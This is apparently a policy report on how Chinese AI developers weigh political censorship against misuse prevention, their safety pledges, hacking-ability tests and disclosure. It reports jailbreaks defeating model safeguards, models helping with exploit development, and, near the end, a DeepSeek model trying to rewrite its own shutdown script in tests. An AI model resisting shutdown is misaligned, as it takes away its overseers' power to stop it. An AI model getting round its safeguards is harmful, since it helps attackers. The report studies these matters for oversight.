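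DeepSeek's safety test has a similar emphasis. Its 28 categories include cybercrime, violence, privacy and eight kinds of discrimination, but none is called politics or is specifically about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. One category, "Threats to National Security", could include subversion or separatism, but the supplement's description of illegal subjects does not explain this category.

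R1's behaviour suggests that DeepSeek did not favour preventing crime and discrimination over restricting politics as heavily as this account implies. R1 gave stock pro-China answers to thousands of political prompts, and such answers appeared even without DeepSeek's filter. The political training may have come from the safety labels or from V3's older training examples, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its data, so outsiders have little chance of tracing the source.

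DeepSeek's silence about politics does not show that politics was a low priority, because a company subject to Chinese censorship has good reason not to publish a list of the subjects it censors. The detail about misuse also does not show that preventing misuse was the top priority, since a scientific journal's readers would expect a safety report.

Moonshot has been unusually open about one attempt to limit misuse. Maier describes its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a launch post, not a technical report, but praises its frank account of how the company measured and reduced the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own exploit test:

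| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the limits | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up some performance to reduce misuse, so at least one Chinese developer has that objective. Removing the hacking material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. The scores fit that aim, since the released model did slightly worse than DeepSeek's rival open-weight model and the unrestricted version would have done better. But other companies' models set that limit, so it rises whenever one of them releases a more capable model.

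Zhipu's safeguards for GLM-5.3 include training and screening, but the screening covers only Zhipu's own service. The company expects others to run its models, and *GLM-5* (2026) acknowledges 21 companies that host the model, including Amazon and Google. On those services, any refusal has to come from the model's weights unless the host adds a filter.

### Politics first, or too little against misuse

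Putting political refusals first in training is different from not training against misuse. A developer could work hard on both kinds of refusal and still put politics first, or it could neglect both.

Chinese developers did train their models against misuse, at least for openly malicious requests. DeepSeek and Zhipu both describe such training, and their models refuse most of these requests when users ask plainly. Kimi K3 also refused most unsafe prompts without Moonshot's filter. A large Qwen model from Alibaba kept its misuse refusals after *Refusal Steering* removed most of its political refusals, so it had evidently learned more than political caution.

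Zhipu and Moonshot released models that had not learned to refuse hacking tasks with no stated bad purpose, and DeepSeek and Moonshot released models whose misuse refusals failed under jailbreaks. This is good evidence for a narrower claim, that their training against misuse was inadequate for these situations, whether or not they intended it to cover them.

Showing that a developer put political control ahead of preventing misuse would require evidence that it chose between them. For example, a company might delay a release to correct political answers but go ahead despite knowing that the model helped with biological weapons. That evidence could come from internal test results and release decisions, but not from refusal rates. The changes from V3 to R1 make it plausible that DeepSeek put politics first in early 2025, but there is no comparable evidence for Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu.

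At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that Chinese developers deliberately restrict political content and also train against obvious misuse, but that several have left serious gaps in their protection against jailbreaks and dual-use hacking. If developers do put political compliance ahead of preventing misuse, the regulator may have set that priority.

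## What the difference shows about catastrophic-risk pledges

A Chinese model's failure to refuse a misuse request is rarely enough to show that its developer has broken a pledge on catastrophic risk. Most of the pledges cover procedures, such as testing a model before release, and a developer can follow these and still release a model that refuses very little. The pledge that comes closest to requiring refusals applies only when a model is dangerous enough to cross a limit the developer itself sets.

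### What the developers promised

Britain and South Korea announced the first of these pledges at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also agreed to:

- test their models for "severe and novel threats", using both their own staff and outsiders
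- assess the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse" before deployment, and how well their safeguards reduce them
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close each model comes to them
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold
- tell the public how they are carrying out these promises, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

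The text does not define "severe risk" or mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each company sets its own thresholds but must explain them and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to put someone in charge of safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and have experts attack their models "prior to their release or update". They also promised to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", protect their data and infrastructure, and inform the public of potential risks.

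The Chinese commitments match the Seoul ones closely in procedure but do not promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is therefore only partly right to describe them as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. The Chinese text prioritizes testing large models in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or hacking. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI.

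CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version that a network of Chinese AI institutions launched in Shanghai in July 2025, comes closer to addressing misuse. It adds a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios", but does not define those scenarios or set a threshold. It also drops an earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents.

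### Who signed which pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen at Seoul. The organisers had approached others, according to Singer. The UK government nevertheless announced that leading companies, "including from China", had promised not to release models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The news service MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the following February.

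| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| 01.AI | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| ByteDance, through its cloud business | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | Not among the first 17 |

The Seoul column reflects the UK government's update of 7 February 2025. Moonshot may have joined the Chinese commitments after the first 17 companies did, and the July 2025 version lists no companies.

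These differences limit which pledges critics can accuse each developer of breaking. DeepSeek did not make the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model, so it cannot have broken that promise by releasing models that resist jailbreaks weakly. Moonshot's models refused no hacking tasks in the British and American tests, but there is no evidence that the company had signed either pledge.

### What a missing refusal can prove

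The table applies the main promises to a model that gives help it arguably should have refused:

| Promise | Pledge | Does the missing refusal break it? | Better evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Both | No | Records showing that the developer did not test |
| Set thresholds or baselines | Both | No | The developer has none |
| Withhold models above the threshold | Seoul | Only if the model is dangerous enough and nothing else contains the risk | The threshold, and tests of the model's ability |
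| Take appropriate measures for open models | Chinese | Possibly, but the text sets no standard | Release without any relevant safeguards |
| Prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios | Chinese, 2025 version | Possibly, if the help is serious | Proof that the help makes serious harm easier |
| Inform the public of risks | Both | No | A serious risk that the developer knew about and did not disclose |

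A missing refusal can be indirect evidence about testing. DeepSeek promised to test its models with simulated attacks before release, yet FAR.AI found that a jailbreak already public for the previous model worked on V4 Pro. DeepSeek may not have tried the jailbreak, or it may have seen it work and released the model anyway. The second possibility would be worrying, but it would not break the promise to test. The Chinese commitments require a process for reducing risks, but they do not make release conditional on passing a test.

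An open-weight model's refusals matter less than its underlying ability because, as CAISI notes, people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. If such a model could give decisive help with a biological attack, training it to refuse would not reliably keep the risk below a threshold. A model that knew too little to help would pose little risk even if it never refused.

Refusals give open models some protection, since some people lack the skill or hardware to run a modified version. But the most dangerous users can disable them, which makes them a weak safeguard for a developer to rely on to satisfy the Seoul commitments. The best evidence of a breach would therefore come from testing what the model can do with its refusals removed and comparing the result with the developer's threshold.

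Refusals and filters are much more effective on a hosted service, because users cannot edit the model. A company that keeps a highly capable model on its own servers could meet the Seoul commitments largely through safeguards that would be inadequate for open weights.

### A worked example with GLM-5.2

Zhipu signed both pledges, and its GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. This is probably the strongest case that missing refusals breached a pledge, but three further questions have to be settled to establish a breach.

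The text of the Seoul commitments does not settle whether they cover GLM-5.2. They apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If this refers to the best models at the time of release, GLM-5.2 arguably falls outside, since UK AISI estimated that it was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If it refers to the best models of May 2024, when the commitments were announced, GLM-5.2 is almost certainly covered. The first reading would exempt any company that stayed slightly behind the leaders, which would make Zhipu's signature nearly meaningless.

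Whether a model is dangerous enough for a pledge to apply depends on the pledge's threshold. For illustration, suppose Zhipu defined intolerable hacking ability by a score on ExploitBench, the test from which CAISI took its tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Zhipu's own results as 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Invented threshold | GLM-5.2 (24.4%) | GLM-5.3 (54.4%) |
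|---|---|---|
| 20% | Above | Above |
| 50% | Below | Above |
| 70% | Below | Below |

Zhipu could release GLM-5.2 under a 50% threshold without breaking the promise, even if the model never refused anything. At the same refusal rate, a 20% threshold would require Zhipu to reduce the risk or withhold the model. A serious threshold would need more than one benchmark, because an attacker also has to find a target, get into its network and avoid detection.

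Zhipu could argue that monitoring on its own service reduces the risk, but that would not prevent misuse by people who download the weights. It could also argue that it had tested the model and decided to allow exploit development because defenders need it. The Seoul commitments allow that judgement as long as the remaining risk stays below the threshold.

CAISI's result therefore does not show that Zhipu broke its promise about releasing dangerous models, but it gives outsiders good reason to ask where Zhipu's threshold lies. If the company had none, it broke its separate promise to set one, regardless of how many tasks GLM-5.2 refused. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risks, but its reviewers found that companies' disclosures still generally fell short and paid too little attention to key kinds of risk.

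GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions are weaker evidence of a breach, because CAISI did not check whether they were correct.

### Whether political controls show that developers could prevent misuse

Critics could argue that Chinese developers evidently know how to restrict a subject, since their models withhold information about Tiananmen and Taiwan. By this argument, if their models help with cyberattacks, the developers must have chosen not to prevent it, and their pledges were insincere.

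The argument overestimates the political controls, because developers do not seem to have a robust political safeguard that they could apply to weapons. Ablove and colleagues eventually got past the filters for every question that the five chatbots blocked, and an automated attack by Liu and colleagues overcame about three quarters of the Chinese models' refusals of harmful political requests.

Censorship can also succeed with weaker controls than preventing catastrophes requires. If 1,000 people ask for forbidden material and a filter stops 95% of them, 50 still get it. That might satisfy a censor who wants to keep most of the public from reading about a protest, but 50 people may be far too many if the material is a workable plan for a biological weapon. China's safety standard accepts a 95% refusal rate on its must-refuse questions, which makes sense for censorship but not for preventing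 catastrophes.

Another reply is that a model can recognise a political subject more easily than a user's intentions. This is persuasive for hacking, where an attacker and a defender may send identical requests, but much less persuasive for biological weapons. The names of dangerous pathogens and the techniques for modifying them are about as recognisable as the names of dissidents, so a developer could block many of those requests by subject. This would also block some students and researchers, but developers already accept such errors in politics, where a single word can trigger a filter on a harmless question.

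Political filters also provide no protection once someone downloads the weights. Hall (2026) writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control. Further training can remove political restrictions in the weights, and it could also remove refusals of weapons requests.

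To meet the safety standard, a company has to write thousands of test questions and keep a long list of keywords. A company that can do this could also write several hundred questions about weapons and hacking and check how its model answers them. It is therefore hard to excuse a signatory that did not test for misuse at all, although it might not have been able to fix every problem that testing would have found.

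Enforcement probably explains much of the difference in effort. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, while the authorities focus on information security and content. A regulator can suspend a service for its political answers, but neither pledge carries a penalty. Several people at the conference argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for safety testing. The restrictions may limit long hacking evaluations with agents, but they hardly justify failing to ask a model a few hundred questions, which takes very little computing power compared with training it.

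The Chinese commitments may come to matter more than their wording suggests. Singer notes that the alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and that its working groups issued recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### What developers did in 2026

Several Chinese developers took steps in 2026 that are hard to reconcile with the view that they ignore catastrophic misuse.

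Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. It launched the model on its own services first and planned to release the weights about two weeks later, after safety tests with selected security companies. The newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) called this a staged release in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Testing before release is supposed to catch this kind of surprise, and Zhipu did catch it. The delay fits the company's promises to test models and to take precautions with open ones.

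But a two-week delay is short, and the release of weights is permanent. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. The delay also does not show what Zhipu would have done if its partners had found a serious danger. In Anthropic's later tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, which suggests that the extra time did not produce robust refusals.

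Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This safeguard suits an open-weight model better than refusals do, because an attacker cannot restore missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals. It is also the kind of measure the Seoul commitments ask for, though Moonshot had not signed them.

The measure was still modest. It lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test from 90.5% to 81%, while the older Kimi K3 scored 33%. Whether the remaining ability is an acceptable risk depends on where the threshold is set. If it were set just above Kimi K3's ability, a score nearly 50 points higher would be difficult to defend.

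Moonshot also opened a review after the security company Mindgard jailbroke two of its models. That is better than dismissing the findings, but a review reduces risk only if it leads to changes. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after the BBC reported Mindgard's findings. When FAR.AI tested that model, the most successful jailbreak still obtained harmful help with nearly every request.

DeepSeek's written commitments went further. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that before openly releasing a model, the company will test it without the filters used in its hosted service. This corrects an important weakness in judging an open model by the developer's app, where those filters affect the results. ChinaTechNews'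 *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval for the hosted service will not automatically allow DeepSeek to release the weights.

For each risk, DeepSeek will place a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Tier | The model's ability | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
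| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's red line |

DeepSeek can pause a release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). This resembles the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models, though DeepSeek had not signed that promise.

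A weakness of the tiers is that they move whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Suppose the best open model scores 80% on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 85%. The new model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 90%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. This is defensible, since a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

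The policy also relies on DeepSeek's own judgement. The company keeps the record of the safety margin internally. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The policy came too late to affect the release of V4 Pro, so DeepSeek has yet to show how it will act when the policy conflicts with a launch.

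About a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, gave a practical reason for testing without filters. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. This result concerns loss of control, not misuse, but it shows how much of a model's behaviour a hosted service can hide. The trend may be better for misuse. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that its monitoring of leading models in early 2026 showed misuse safeguards improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

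### How few safety tests developers publish

Outsiders can rarely check whether Chinese developers keep their promises to test. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

| What the company published | Models | Share |
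|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine models in the middle row are among the 31 in the row above. Seven of the nine companies, all except Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the Chinese commitments by December 2024.

The survey does not show that these companies broke their promises in 95% of cases. Many of the 857 models came out before either pledge existed, and a company may have tested a model privately. The Chinese commitments require companies to disclose their safety measures and potential risks, but not to publish test results for every model. Without a matching count for American developers, the survey also can't show that Chinese ones disclose less.

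The lack of published test results is a more direct problem for the pledges than missing refusals are. The signatories asked the public to trust their testing, and the CnAISDA text invites "the oversight of all stakeholders". Without published results, people outside a company cannot tell whether it tested for biological misuse and found little danger or never tested for it at all.

CAICT, the state-backed institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, could supply some of the missing evidence. When it announced the 2025 commitments, it said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on verifying their claims through testing. According to ChinAI, CAICT's partnership with the alliance helps it get companies to take part in its safety tests. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, so they seldom show which signatories' models failed.
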